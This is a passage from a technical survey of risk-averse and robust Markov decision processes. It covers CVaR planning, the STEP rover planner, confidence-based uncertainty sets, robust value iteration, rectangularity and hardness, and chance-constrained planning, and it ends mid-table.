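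Much of the 2015 work is still valid. Hau and colleagues confirm that the recursion gives the right CVaR for a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the adversary's factors, and they suspect that this is why the error went unnoticed for eight years. The equivalence theorem is also correct, as is the running-reward method, which never swaps the maximum and the minimum. A similar recursion finds the best policy for VaR, where both operations are maximizations and their order makes no difference.

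The grid results also remain valid, since they are counts of simulated failures, but they no longer show that the policy had the best possible CVaR. Several later papers relied on the recursion, including one on motion planning for automated vehicles. Anyone with a policy from this family can check it by simulating many runs and comparing the average of the worst fraction alpha of outcomes with the value the program gave. In the counterexample, a few thousand runs would be enough to distinguish −14 from 4.

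### Easier objectives and a fielded planner

*Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty by taking the CVaR of the cost in a single period, after the system has settled into steady operation. There is no running total to track, so a policy needs only the current state. The method learns from one continuous run, without known transition probabilities, and updates the boundary of the tail, the value of each action and the policy together.

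Convergence is guaranteed only locally. If the learned policy gets close enough to a good deterministic policy late enough in training, and the deterministic policy's actions are strictly better than the alternatives, the learned policy converges to it. That policy may not be the best overall. In tests on machine replacement and energy storage, Wang and colleagues report smaller average CVaR gaps than an earlier method of the same type. They also point out that the criterion does not distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters. A battery operator who could survive ten bad days spread over a year, but not ten in a row, would need a different criterion.

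The planner STEP (Stochastic Traversability Evaluation and Planning), built mainly at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses iterated CVaR to steer robots over rough ground. In *STEP*, Fan, Otsu and colleagues (2021) first turn laser scans into a map that gives each cell a mean traversal cost and a standard deviation, both combining hazards such as collision, steps, tipping over and slipping. They assume that the hazards' costs are independent and normally distributed, so a cell's CVaR is its mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. The multiple is about 1.75 for the worst tenth of outcomes and 2.06 for the worst twentieth. (Their alpha is one minus the tail fraction, so their 0.95 is 0.05 here.) A standard route search then finds a path with a low total of these CVaR values, and a second planner works out the robot's movements over the next short stretch.

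The formula is fast because STEP can add up the cells one by one, but the resulting iterated CVaR can be much larger than the static CVaR of the total. If 100 cells have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and CVaR averages over the worst tenth of outcomes, STEP adds 175 to the cost of the path. The static CVaR would add only 17.5, because independent errors partly cancel. The larger figure is right if all the errors go the same way, for instance because the robot has misjudged its own position.

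Fan and colleagues ran 50 simulations with random maps and goals 8 metres away. Planning for the worst 5 percent of outcomes produced long detours, while planning for nearly all outcomes produced shorter, riskier paths. They then sent a wheeled robot through two levels of an abandoned subway, about 200 by 100 metres, and a four-legged robot through a lava tube in California. The four-legged robot walked 420 metres in 24 minutes, covered 1,205 square metres and safely reached every goal it received.

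These runs show that CVaR planning works in real time on real robots. They provide little evidence about whether CVaR prevented any accidents, because Fan and colleagues report no run of a mean-based planner over the same ground. The closest comparison is their remark that an earlier planner, which ignored uncertainty, often switched back and forth between routes as noise made obstacles appear and disappear.

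*STEP* (Dixit, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that competed in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence research contest for robots exploring tunnels, underground urban sites and caves. This version adds detectors for holes, mud and water, and switches the walking robot's gait according to the risk. Both versions change the risk level during a run. If the robot gets stuck and no route is safe enough, STEP gradually widens the tail, moving towards the plain mean, until it finds a way out. This is sensible for a robot that would otherwise stay stuck, but it sacrifices time consistency, which iterated CVaR guarantees only while alpha stays fixed.

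## Building an uncertainty set from data

CVaR planning needs only one model, but optimizing the worst-case mean requires an uncertainty set, and the designer has to decide which models belong in it. A designer who builds the set from data can attach a confidence level to the result.

Suppose a procedure builds uncertainty sets that contain the true model at least 95 percent of the time. When a set contains the true model, the policy's worst mean return over the set cannot exceed its true mean return. The computed worst case is therefore a lower bound on the true mean return, with at least 95 percent confidence. Grand-Clément leaves the proof as an exercise. The result requires the recorded transitions to come from the same probabilities that the policy will face.

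### Intervals on each probability

The simplest set gives each transition probability a lower and an upper limit. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) computes these limits with the exact Clopper-Pearson interval (1934), treating each visit to a state as a trial that either led to a given next state or didn't.

For the cart with one breakdown in ten trips, the 95 percent interval for the breakdown rate runs from 0.003 to 0.445. At the upper end, the best policy is to go slow on both legs, so the robust planner chooses that policy, which yields 12. Ten breakdowns in a hundred trips give the same estimate but a narrower interval, from 0.049 to 0.176. With this interval, the robust planner goes fast on both legs, for a worst-case mean of 15.0.

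Ten trips without a breakdown would still leave an interval from 0 to 0.31 for the probability of a breakdown. Intervals therefore allow a positive probability for outcomes that nobody has observed, if the designer listed them as possible next states. Each probability must stay within its interval, but several can reach their limits together.

When there are many intervals, some will miss their true values by chance, so designers usually divide the permitted error equally among them. With five intervals, each one needs 99 percent confidence to give 95 percent confidence that all five contain their true values.

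### Balls around the estimate

A ball contains every distribution within a chosen distance, the radius, of the estimate. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences between the probabilities, so the adversary can move at most half the radius in probability. With a radius of 0.2, it can move 0.1 from the best next state to the worst, even if the estimate for the worst state was zero. The L1 distance ignores how far apart the states are, so moving probability to a stop one centimetre from the expected spot counts the same as moving it to a stop in another building.

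The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the estimate q to another distribution p is the sum of p × log(p/q) over the next states. If q is zero for some state and p is not, the sum is infinite, so no ball of finite radius around q contains a distribution that gives that state positive probability. If the cart doesn't break down in any of its ten trial trips, every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball around the resulting estimate gives a breakdown zero probability.

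One remedy is to add an imaginary observation of every outcome before computing the estimate. Another is to reverse the roles of p and q, which gives a divergence that Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) list as Burg entropy in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*. The reversed ball can include models that add new outcomes, but not models that remove an outcome the estimate includes. It also helps to check how a paper defines a familiar set, since *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) restricts even its L1 balls to models that put no probability where the estimate has none.

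The Wasserstein distance between two distributions takes into account how far apart outcomes are. It is the smallest total, over all ways of turning one distribution into the other, of the probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose a robot stopped at either 10 or 11 metres in every trial. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1 metres lets the adversary move 10 percent of the probability from 11 to 12 metres, or 1 percent from 11 to 21 metres, even though the robot never stopped at 12 or 21 metres in the trials. The adversary can't move a large amount of probability a long way, which often matches what a designer believes about a physical system. However, the designer has to supply a meaningful distance between states, which may not exist for states such as "parcel delivered" and "battery dead".

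### How large the radius has to be

Weissman and colleagues published the standard bound for the L1 distance in 2003. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give a short proof of a bound of this kind:

1. The L1 distance between the estimate and the truth is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states.
2. For one group, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that n samples overstate its probability by r/2 or more to exp(−n × r²/2).
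3. S next states form 2^S − 2 groups, leaving out the empty group and the group of all states. Adding up their chances gives a total of at most (2^S − 2) × exp(−n × r²/2).
4. Setting this total equal to the permitted error delta and solving for r gives the radius:

r = the square root of [ (2/n) × ln((2^S − 2)/delta) ].

With five next states there are 30 groups. For 100 samples and 95 percent confidence, the radius for one state-action pair is the square root of 0.02 × ln(600), or 0.36. If 100 pairs must all be covered at once, each gets a hundredth of the permitted error probability, and the radius rises to 0.47. The increase is small because the number of pairs is inside the logarithm. The radius falls only with the square root of n, so reducing it to 0.1 for all 100 pairs would take about 2,200 samples per pair, or 220,000 altogether.

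The number of next states matters more because it is an exponent inside the logarithm, so the samples needed per state-action pair grow roughly in proportion to it. A larger model also has more pairs, so Petrik and Russell estimate that the whole dataset must grow with about the square of the number of states.

They also show that if the designer knows the order of the next states from best to worst, S groups are enough instead of 2^S − 2. For a single pair with five next states, the radius falls only from 0.36 to 0.30, but with 100 next states it falls to about a third of what it would otherwise be. They call the assumption restrictive, though it can hold in inventory problems, where more stock is never worse.

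*Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution* (2018) tightens the L1 bounds in another way, by first bounding the Kullback-Leibler divergence and then applying Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the L1 distance by the square root of twice the divergence.

Wasserstein radii depend on the dimension of the data. For continuous data with three or more dimensions, the distance between the sample and the true distribution typically shrinks as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d is the dimension, so halving the radius in ten dimensions takes about a thousand times as many samples. *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2021) derives explicit constants for such radii and recommends the precise results for "reasonably low-dimensional data".

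*A General Framework for Learning-Based Distributionally Robust MPC of Markov Jump Systems* (2021) compares several of these bounds with the errors in 200 simulated runs and finds the bound on total variation (half the L1 distance) almost tight. The bound in the worked example is looser. If the five next states are equally likely, the L1 error stays below about 0.26 in 95 percent of samples, while the bound is 0.36.

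### Sets shaped by the decision

Even an exact radius gives a larger set than the decision needs. Suppose the five next states are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, values that Petrik and Russell use in one of their tests, and each turned up 20 times in 100 samples. The estimated mean is 3. With a radius of 0.36, the adversary moves 0.18 of the probability from the state worth 5 to the state worth 1, which lowers the mean by 0.72 to 2.28. But an ordinary one-sided 95 percent lower limit on the mean is about 2.77, so a reduction of 0.23 would be enough.

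The ball is so large because it must contain the true distribution whichever group of states had its probability misestimated, while sampling error harms this decision only if it overstates the probability of the good states. In general, a 95 percent region guarantees the lower bound simultaneously for every policy and every way of valuing the next states, although the designer needs it only for the policy that will be used.

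Petrik and Russell reduce the excess with Bayesian sets. The designer chooses a prior distribution over the transition probabilities, updates it with the data and draws many models from the updated distribution (1,000 for each state-action pair in their tests). Their simpler set is the smallest L1 ball around the average model that contains the required share of the draws.

Their second method, RSVF ("robustification with sensible value functions"), fits the ball to the values of the next states:

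1. Start with a guess at those values. For each state-action pair, compute the mean next value under every draw, and find the level that the required share of draws reach or exceed.
2. Choose the smallest ball that contains at least one model at or below this level. If the list holds several guesses, the ball must do this for each of them.
3. Solve the robust MDP with these balls, which produces new values.
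4. Stop if every ball also contains a sufficiently pessimistic model for the new values. Otherwise add the new values to the list and repeat.

For the five-state example, with a prior that treats all distributions as equally likely, the sets compare as follows:

| Set, from 100 samples | L1 radius | Worst-case mean |
|---|---|---|
| L1 bound covering 100 pairs | 0.47 | 2.10 |
| L1 bound for one pair | 0.36 | 2.28 |
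| Five exact intervals at 99% each | – | about 2.4 |
| Bayesian ball for one pair | about 0.25 | about 2.5 |
| Set shaped by the known values | – | 2.77 |

With a single guess on the list, the RSVF ball can shrink to one pessimistic model. The ball then no longer probably contains the true model, and a designer who changes the reward must build it again. The guarantee also relies on the prior. In the paper's conference version, Russel and Petrik say that RSVF does not work when the designer needs a frequentist guarantee, one that holds whatever the true model is. The procedure may also fail to finish, so their program switches to the simpler Bayesian balls after 100 rounds.

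Each method was judged by the gap between its guaranteed return and the return of the best policy under the true model. In the one-step test, the Bayesian balls had a smaller gap than the standard L1 sets, and RSVF had the smallest. The guarantee never failed for the L1 sets or the Bayesian balls, and it failed in the intended 5 percent of trials for RSVF. On RiverSwim, a small benchmark, the Bayesian balls helped only slightly because the prior carried little information, while RSVF helped significantly. In a population-control problem with an informative prior, both improved the bound. No robust method's guarantee failed in these two problems, so even RSVF was more cautious than its confidence level required.

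These results show tighter guarantees but not that the policies achieved higher returns, and the one-step test involved no choice of action. That test also drew the true models from the same prior that the Bayesian methods assumed, so it did not show how they perform when the prior is wrong. However, Petrik and Russell also favoured the standard sets in the comparison by making them less cautious, treating any transition missing from the data as impossible. With 100 samples, a next state with a probability of 2 percent has about a 13 percent chance of not appearing in the data, and the L1 guarantee no longer covers such a case.

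### Ranges picked by hand

Deep reinforcement learning usually uses a simulator with adjustable settings instead of a table of counts. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Hwang and Hong, 2023) lists mass, friction, sensor noise and floor type as things that can differ between a simulated robot and a real one. A designer might allow a mass between 9 and 11 kilograms and a friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.8.

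Each combination of settings determines the transition probabilities in every state, so the set includes models in which the robot is too heavy everywhere but not models in which it is heavy only when it turns left. The set is therefore much smaller than a collection of separate balls, which helps if the physics is right. But it also excludes any error that no change in mass or friction could reproduce, such as a delay in the motors.

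A designer who weighs the robot repeatedly and measures friction on a random sample of floors can use the data to give each parameter range a confidence level, but many ranges are simply judgements. Domain randomization trains a policy on random draws from the ranges and maximizes its average return. It assumes, as Hwang and Hong describe it, that the policy will cope with the real world if the simulator varies enough. The method provides no way to determine how much variation is enough.

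Hand-picked sets also exist for transition probabilities. In the contamination set, the next state follows the nominal model with probability 1 − R and an arbitrary distribution with probability R. Hwang and Hong object that this lets a drone jump to any state in one step, when a gust could only push it to a nearby one. A single impossible jump can dominate a worst-case calculation. Their "adjacent" set limits the arbitrary distribution to states that the nominal model can reach from the current one under some action. This removes the impossible jumps, but like the Kullback-Leibler ball, the set cannot include hazards missing from the nominal model. For example, if the simulator omits a power line, no model in the set includes the drone hitting it.

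In both sets, R is a hyperparameter that the designer chooses, so it comes with no stated probability that the set contains the real system. Setting R to 0.1, for example, does not make that probability 90 percent. A correctly computed worst-case return is still a lower bound on the policy's return under every model in the set. If the real system is outside the set, only testing can show how the policy behaves.

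### Models with independent parts

Schnitzer and colleagues reduce the need for data by using the system's structure. In a factored MDP, a state consists of several components, each with its own transition probabilities. Their example is a network of computers in which each machine's chance of failing depends on its own state and the states of the machines connected to it.

Ten machines that either work or fail have 1,024 joint next states. After 100 samples of one state-action pair, the L1 bound for the joint distribution gives a radius of 3.8, which rules out no distribution because the L1 distance between any two is at most 2. Treating the machines separately leaves ten distributions with two outcomes each, and the same bound puts every failure rate within about 0.17 of its estimate. Each machine's estimate can also use samples from other joint states where that machine's own conditions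 are the same.

Recombining the parts can lose this gain. Schnitzer and colleagues prove that a joint ball covers all the combinations if its radius is the sum of the separate radii, but in the ten-machine example that sum is 3.5, again more than 2. Giving each joint probability its own interval also admits impossible combinations. If one component's probability lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and another's between 0.1 and 0.3, their product can reach 0.18 only when both are at their upper limits, but separate intervals also allow the other joint probabilities to take values that are impossible at those limits. On seven benchmarks, using separate intervals worsened the guaranteed value by 8 to 36 percent. McCormick envelopes, a tighter set of linear constraints, matched the exact answer to the precision reported.

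In an aircraft collision-avoidance problem at 99.99 percent confidence, the method with McCormick envelopes needed 60,000 simulated trajectories to match the guarantee that an unfactored model reached with a million. This reduction in data depends on the components being independent given the current state and action. Two machines that each fail 10 percent of the time will fail together 1 percent of the time if they are independent, but up to 10 percent if they share a power supply. With an upper limit of 15 percent on each failure rate, the factored set allows a joint rate of at most 2.25 percent, so it excludes the 10 percent case.

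### Data with a hidden cause

More samples do not help if the data are confounded, meaning that something unrecorded influenced both the action and its result. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) illustrates this with the video game Pong. An expert hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. A learner that watches recordings with the opponent masked out sees centre shots succeed and overrates them. An uncertainty set built around the learner's estimate would shrink towards the wrong model as the recordings accumulate.

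Their uncertainty set comes from asking what the recordings cannot reveal. Suppose the expert chose action x in a fraction f of the visits to a state. The data show what followed in those visits, but not what x would have led to in the others, so the bound assumes the worst for them:

lower bound for x = f × (the usual estimate) + (1 − f) × (the lowest reward + the discounted value of the worst next state).

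If the expert plays a centre shot 10 percent of the time and 90 percent of those shots win a point, the lower bound for a single step is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, taking 0 as the lowest reward. More recordings would not change this bound. For the transitions, this is the contamination set with R = 1 − f, except that the data now determine R. The bound is extremely pessimistic for any action that the expert rarely took.

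To handle images, Li and colleagues built the bound into a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. They report that it consistently outperformed the standard version in twelve Atari games with masked inputs. The proof does not fully apply to this version, because the program looks for the worst next state by sampling states at random and taking the one with the lowest estimated value, so it can miss a worse one. The underlying model also draws the hidden factor afresh at every step, whereas an opponent's position in Pong depends on where it was in the previous frame.

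## Solving a robust Markov decision process

Given an uncertainty set, the planner has to find the policy with the highest worst-case mean return over that set. If the set has a suitable structure, dynamic programming still works, except that the adversary chooses the probabilities of the next states before the planner averages over them.

### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary MDP, the Bellman equation gives the value of a state as the reward for the best action plus the discounted mean value of the next state. The robust version replaces that mean with the lowest mean the set allows:

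V(state) = the maximum over actions of [ reward + discount × the minimum over p in the set for that state and action of the sum over next states of p(next state) × V(next state) ].

The adversary solves the inner minimization problem. Suppose an action has three possible next states with estimated probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and values (10, 5, 0), so the estimated mean is 8. With an L1 radius of 0.2, the adversary can move 0.1 of the probability, and it moves this from the state worth 10 to the state worth 0. The probabilities become (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the mean drops to 7. If the action's reward is 2 and the discount factor is 0.9, its score is 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 8.3 instead of 9.2.

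The same rule solves the inner problem for an L1 ball of any size. The program sorts the next states by value, adds half the radius to the probability of the worst state, and removes the same amount from the best, moving on to the next best if the best state's probability reaches zero. With a radius of 1.6, it removes 0.7 from the first state and 0.1 from the second, which leaves a mean of 0.5.

For a Kullback-Leibler ball, a standard formula replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number, λ. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use it in this form:

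worst mean = the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of [ −λ × log(the estimated mean of exp(−V/λ)) − λ × radius ].

With a radius of 0.05, the best λ in the example is about 11.8 and the mean drops to about 6.9. The adversary produces this lower mean by multiplying each probability by exp(−V/λ) and rescaling, which gives probabilities of roughly (0.565, 0.247, 0.188).

### Value iteration and the growth of small errors

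Robust value iteration repeats this step for the whole model:

1. Start with a guess at the value of every state, such as zero.
2. For each state and action, solve the inner problem using the current values.
3. Set each state's new value to the score of its best action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values barely change, then choose the action with the best score in each state.

Each sweep multiplies the largest possible error by the discount factor, as in an ordinary MDP. A bound that Grand-Clément gives shows that 922 sweeps are enough to bring every value within 0.01 of the right answer if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and the initial values are zero. Values that accurate only guarantee a policy within 1.98 of the best, and guaranteeing one within 0.01 takes up to 1,450 sweeps.

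The adversary acts at every step of a run, so a small uncertainty about one transition probability can have a large effect on the total reward. Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 per step until it fails, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a failure probability of f at each step. Its value satisfies V = 1 + 0.99 × (1 − f) × V, so V = 1 / (1 − 0.99 × (1 − f)). This is 50.3 at f = 0.01 and 25.2 at f = 0.03. An adversary who could raise f from 0.01 to 0.03 for only one step would reduce the value by about 1.

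The size of the effect depends on how far ahead the planner looks. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same change in f lowers the value from 9.2 to 7.9, a drop of 14 percent instead of half. The larger drop is justified if the true failure rate could be 0.03 at every step.

### Rectangular sets

Value iteration solves the inner problem separately for each state or state-action pair, so the solutions must combine into one model that belongs to the set. A set is rectangular by state and action if each state-action pair has its own set of distributions and every combination is allowed. It is rectangular by state if the probabilities for different actions in the same state may be linked but those in different states may not. This weaker property holds if any model that copies some states' transitions from one member of the set and the rest from another also belongs to the set.

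An uncertainty set that is rectangular only by state can require a randomized policy. Suppose a boat earns 10 for crossing a bay by a north or a south channel. An east wind blocks the north channel and a west wind blocks the south one. The probability p of an east wind could be anything from 0 to 1. If the captain always goes north, the worst case is p = 1 and the boat earns nothing. If the captain always goes south, the boat earns nothing at p = 0. But if the captain tosses a fair coin to choose the channel, the mean return is 5 whatever p is.

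If the set were rectangular by state and action, the adversary could use a different p for each channel and block both, so tossing the coin would not help. For such sets, there is a best policy that takes one fixed action in each state. Grand-Clément points out that a randomized policy can be hard to explain to practitioners, for example when the actions are medical treatments.

A shared budget can also link the actions. Suppose a second action leads to the same three next states with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0), for a mean of 7.5, and an L1 budget of 0.2 covers both actions together. Always taking the first action guarantees 7, because the adversary uses the whole budget on it. Taking each action half the time guarantees 7.25.

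Suppose the harbour master now sends the boat at random to a north dock or a south dock, and each dock leads to only one channel. The same p now affects two states, so the set is not rectangular. The mean return is 5 for every p, but value iteration uses p = 1 at the north dock and p = 0 at the south dock, and gives 0. It effectively solves the problem for a larger, rectangular set. The result is a valid lower bound, but it can be far too low.

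Grand-Clément proves that the recursion gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, discount factor and starting distribution only if the set of models, with all their mixtures added, is rectangular by state.

Those mixtures also affect whether the policy needs memory. Suppose the captain crosses once a day with a discount factor of 0.9, and the wind blows from the same side all season, so p is either 0 or 1. Tossing a coin every day is worth 50. Tossing it once, seeing whether the boat gets through and then using the open channel every day is worth 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 95. If the adversary can also choose p = 0.5, the first crossing does not help predict the next one, and the guarantee drops to 50. Sets that are rectangular by state therefore have to include all mixtures of their models to guarantee that a best policy without memory exists, a condition that sets rectangular by state and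 action do not need.

### Why general sets are hard

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that for general uncertainty sets, computing the worst-case return of even a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every instance, and most researchers doubt that one exists. Ho and colleagues note that every optimal policy may also have to be randomized and depend on the whole history of the run.

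Grand-Clément adapts a short proof by Joel Goh and coauthors:

1. A traveller moves at random between n cities and earns 1 for each visit home, including the start. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road.
2. The probabilities out of each city must sum to one, and so must the probabilities into it. The second condition links the choices in different cities, so the set is not rectangular.
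3. That condition also means that the average time between visits home cannot exceed n steps.
4. Under discounting, the adversary does the most harm by bringing the traveller home exactly every n steps. This is possible only if some route visits every city once and returns to the start.
5. The worst-case return therefore reveals whether such a route exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. With ten cities and a discount factor of 0.9, a route exists exactly when the worst-case return is 1 / (1 − 0.9^10), or about 1.54.

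Finding the best policy for a known model is much easier because the set of policies is itself rectangular, meaning that the planner can choose the action in each state independently.

### Iterated risk measures as rectangular sets

The link between iterated CVaR and rectangular sets extends to other coherent risk measures, because each one is a worst-case mean. In 2012, Takayuki Osogami showed this equivalence between iterated risk measures and robust MDPs for a family of coherent measures. A program that solves robust MDPs can therefore also solve the iterated risk problem. With CVaR, the adversary can multiply each estimated probability by up to 1/alpha. In the three-state example with alpha = 0.5, it changes the probabilities to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which lowers the mean to 6.

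The equivalence gives a way to judge how cautious a risk level is. In the machine example, raising the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.03 triples it, so iterated CVaR at alpha = 1/3 also gives a value of 25.2. This setting halves the machine's value, although a designer might consider one third mild. Static CVaR at the same level is even lower, about 17, because the worst third of runs all fail within about 41 steps.

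### Running time

Each sweep of value iteration takes little computation for L1 sets that are rectangular by state and action, because the inner problem needs little more than sorting. Policy iteration instead starts with some policy, finds the worst model for it, computes the resulting values, switches to better actions, and repeats until no action changes.

Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets* that policy iteration finds the exact answer for two kinds of uncertainty set that are rectangular by state and action, one using the L1 distance and the other the L-infinity distance (the largest change in any single probability). For a fixed discount factor, the number of arithmetic operations grows polynomially with the numbers of states and actions and does not depend on how many digits the probabilities have. The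 guarantee weakens as the planner looks further ahead, because the bound on the number of policy changes contains the factor log(1 − discount) / log(discount), which is about 22 at a discount factor of 0.9, 458 at 0.99 and 6,900 at 0.999.

Exact answers are harder to compute for the Euclidean distance. Even with no actions to choose, deciding whether the worst-case value reaches a threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots of whole numbers reaches a given whole number. According to Asadi and colleagues, that problem has been open since 1976 and has no known polynomial-time algorithm. This matters little in practice, because value iteration can still approximate the answer to any desired precision.

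Sets that are rectangular only by state take more work, since each update is a small game between the planner and the adversary. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem solved each game with a commercial solver, an approach that Ho and colleagues consider suitable mainly for small problems. Ho and colleagues' method works for sets with a shared budget and breaks the game into simpler problems. For a given target value, it finds the smallest change to each action's probabilities that lowers the action's score to the target. The right target is the one at which these changes use up the budget. In the two-action example, lowering the scores from 8 and 7.5 to 7.25 takes changes of 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to the budget of 0.2.

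Ho and colleagues report that their algorithms run several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers on synthetic problems and standard benchmarks. They also report that the algorithms are often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving the ordinary MDP. For models small enough to write out as a table, the extra computing time is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid the robust version.

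### Progress on sets that are not rectangular

Rectangular sets let every estimate be wrong in the worst direction at once, which is often unlikely. Suppose the machine uses one of 50 parts at random in each step, and each part's failure probability has an estimate of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.01. A rectangular set that lets every part reach 0.03 gives a value of 25.2. But if the estimation errors are independent, the average failure probability has a standard error of only 0.0014. The value is still about 44 when that average is two standard errors above its estimate. If all 50 estimates depend on the same faulty sensor, however, 25.2 may be right.

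Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study an uncertainty set that puts one limit on the total error across all states and actions. They compare it to a ball inside a cube, where the cube is the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In ten dimensions, the ball fills 0.25 percent of the cube. Volume overstates the difference for the planner, whose worst-case return depends on how far the adversary can move from the centre. The corner of a ten-dimensional cube is about 3.2 times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. If the return falls at the same constant rate in each of the ten directions, the worst-case loss in return is about 3.2 times as large for the rectangular set as for the ball.

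Kumar and colleagues argue that the 2013 hardness proof does not apply to these sets, because the proof needs many separate linear constraints and their set has a single limit. Their method splits the ball into infinitely many rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the total error among the state-action pairs, and then searches for the most harmful division. They report that it does much better than a brute-force search.

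This makes the problem "potentially tractable", in their words, but the fact that one hardness proof no longer applies does not show that a fast algorithm exists. The method also evaluates a given policy rather than finding the best one, and it assumes a radius so small that no change within the ball could make a probability negative. If some action has 1,000 possible next states, at least one has a probability of 0.001 or less, so with the Euclidean distance the radius for the entire model could be no more than about 0.001.

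### How many samples a robust policy needs

The planner may have to learn the nominal model from samples. Wang and colleagues assume a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action. They fix the radius of the uncertainty set around the simulator's true probabilities and ask how many draws are enough to find a nearly optimal policy for that set. The radius represents a difference between the simulator and the real world, so more samples do not reduce it.

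Ordinary reinforcement learning in this setting needs a number of samples proportional to

states × actions / [ (1 − discount)³ × error² ],

ignoring constants and logarithms. For robust learning, the number depends on the type of set. The table compares the bounds that Wang and colleagues prove or cite for a discount factor of 0.99, a radius of 0.1 and a smallest nonzero transition probability of 0.01. Each figure is a multiple of the requirement for ordinary learning.

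| Set | Samples known to be enough | Samples known to be necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chi-squared | 33 | 11 |
| Kullback-Leibler, best earlier upper bound | 10,000 | – |
| Kullback-Leibler, new bounds | 64 | 11 |

These figures show how the bounds grow, not actual sample counts, and a radius of 0.1 means something different for each distance. Still, the new result removes most of the extra samples that Kullback-Leibler sets seemed to require. For a very small radius, the new bound is of the same order as the bound for ordinary learning.

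The total-variation row shows that robust learning can need less data than ordinary learning. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can always shift a tenth of the probability to the worst state, which limits how much state values can differ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the values of any two states differ by at most about 9, compared with up to 100 in an ordinary MDP. The policy is easier to learn because the robust objective disregards much of what a good state could lead to, which leaves a smaller spread of values to estimate.

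### Images and continuous control

These guarantees all assume a finite list of states, and the algorithms usually store a value for each one. A model with 10,000 states and ten actions has up to a billion transition probabilities, although in practice most are often zero. A robot arm with seven joints has seven angles and seven speeds, and dividing each into only ten levels gives 10^14 states. The number of possible 84 by 84 pixel greyscale images with 256 shades has about 17,000 digits. The sample bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, so they are too large to be useful at this scale.

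When a neural network replaces the table, correcting the value of one state also changes the values of others, so the proof that each sweep shrinks the error no longer applies.

The inner problem is also harder to estimate from experience. Ordinary methods can learn from single transitions because the value of one sampled next state is an unbiased estimate of the ordinary mean, but it is not an unbiased estimate of the worst-case mean. If a program puts a single sampled state into the Kullback-Leibler formula, the expression reduces to V − λ × radius, which is highest at λ = 0, so the result is V itself. Averaged over many samples, the three-state example then gives the ordinary mean of 8 instead of the worst-case mean of 6.9, and the program loses its protection without any error message. To avoid this, a program needs many samples of the same transition or some other way to estimate the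 adversary's effect.

A camera image also usually shows only part of the state. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) show in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that, as with worst-case CVaR above, no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent with a partial view has a policy that guarantees reaching a goal, or avoiding a danger, with at least a given probability. This is true even when the transition probabilities are known exactly, so the difficulty comes from the partial view rather than from the uncertainty set.

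## Planning and learning under a limit on the probability of failure

Robust planning maximizes the worst-case mean reward, but a policy that does this can still fail often if each failure reduces the reward only slightly. A chance constraint limits how often the policy fails, regardless of how much each failure reduces the reward. Checking this limit for a single action took one comparison, but a run of many steps can fail at any step, so the probability of at least one failure accumulates over the run.

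### A limit for each step or for the whole run

Suppose a robot drives alongside a wall for 20 steps, and touching the wall counts as failure. If the designer allows a 5 percent chance of failure at each step and errors at different steps are independent, the robot could touch the wall in up to 64 percent of its runs (1 − 0.95^20). Some planners still use per-step limits. In *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics*, Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros (2026) give the example of CC-RRT, a 2010 route planner for linear systems with Gaussian noise.

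The union bound turns a limit for the whole run into a limit for each step. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so 20 steps with a risk of 0.25 percent each have a total risk of at most 5 percent.

The bound holds whether or not the errors are related, but the relation determines how much unnecessary caution it adds. If the errors are independent, the total risk is 4.9 percent, so the bound adds almost no unnecessary caution. If the robot misjudges its position at the start and carries the same error through all 20 steps, the total risk is only 0.25 percent, one-twentieth of what the designer allowed.

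### From a probability to a safety margin

To plan with these limits, the planner converts each probability into a distance. Suppose the robot's sideways error is Gaussian, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The error exceeds 2.81 standard deviations towards the wall with a probability of 0.25 percent, so the planned path must stay at least 2.81 × 0.5 = 1.40 metres from the wall. This method, called constraint tightening, lets the planner ignore the noise and solve an ordinary route problem with the wall 1.40 metres closer.

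The multiple of 2.81 applies only if the error is Gaussian. The table compares this assumption with two others, for an error with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Assumption about the error | Margin for a risk of 0.25% per step | Risk per step at a margin of 1.40 m |
|---|---|---|
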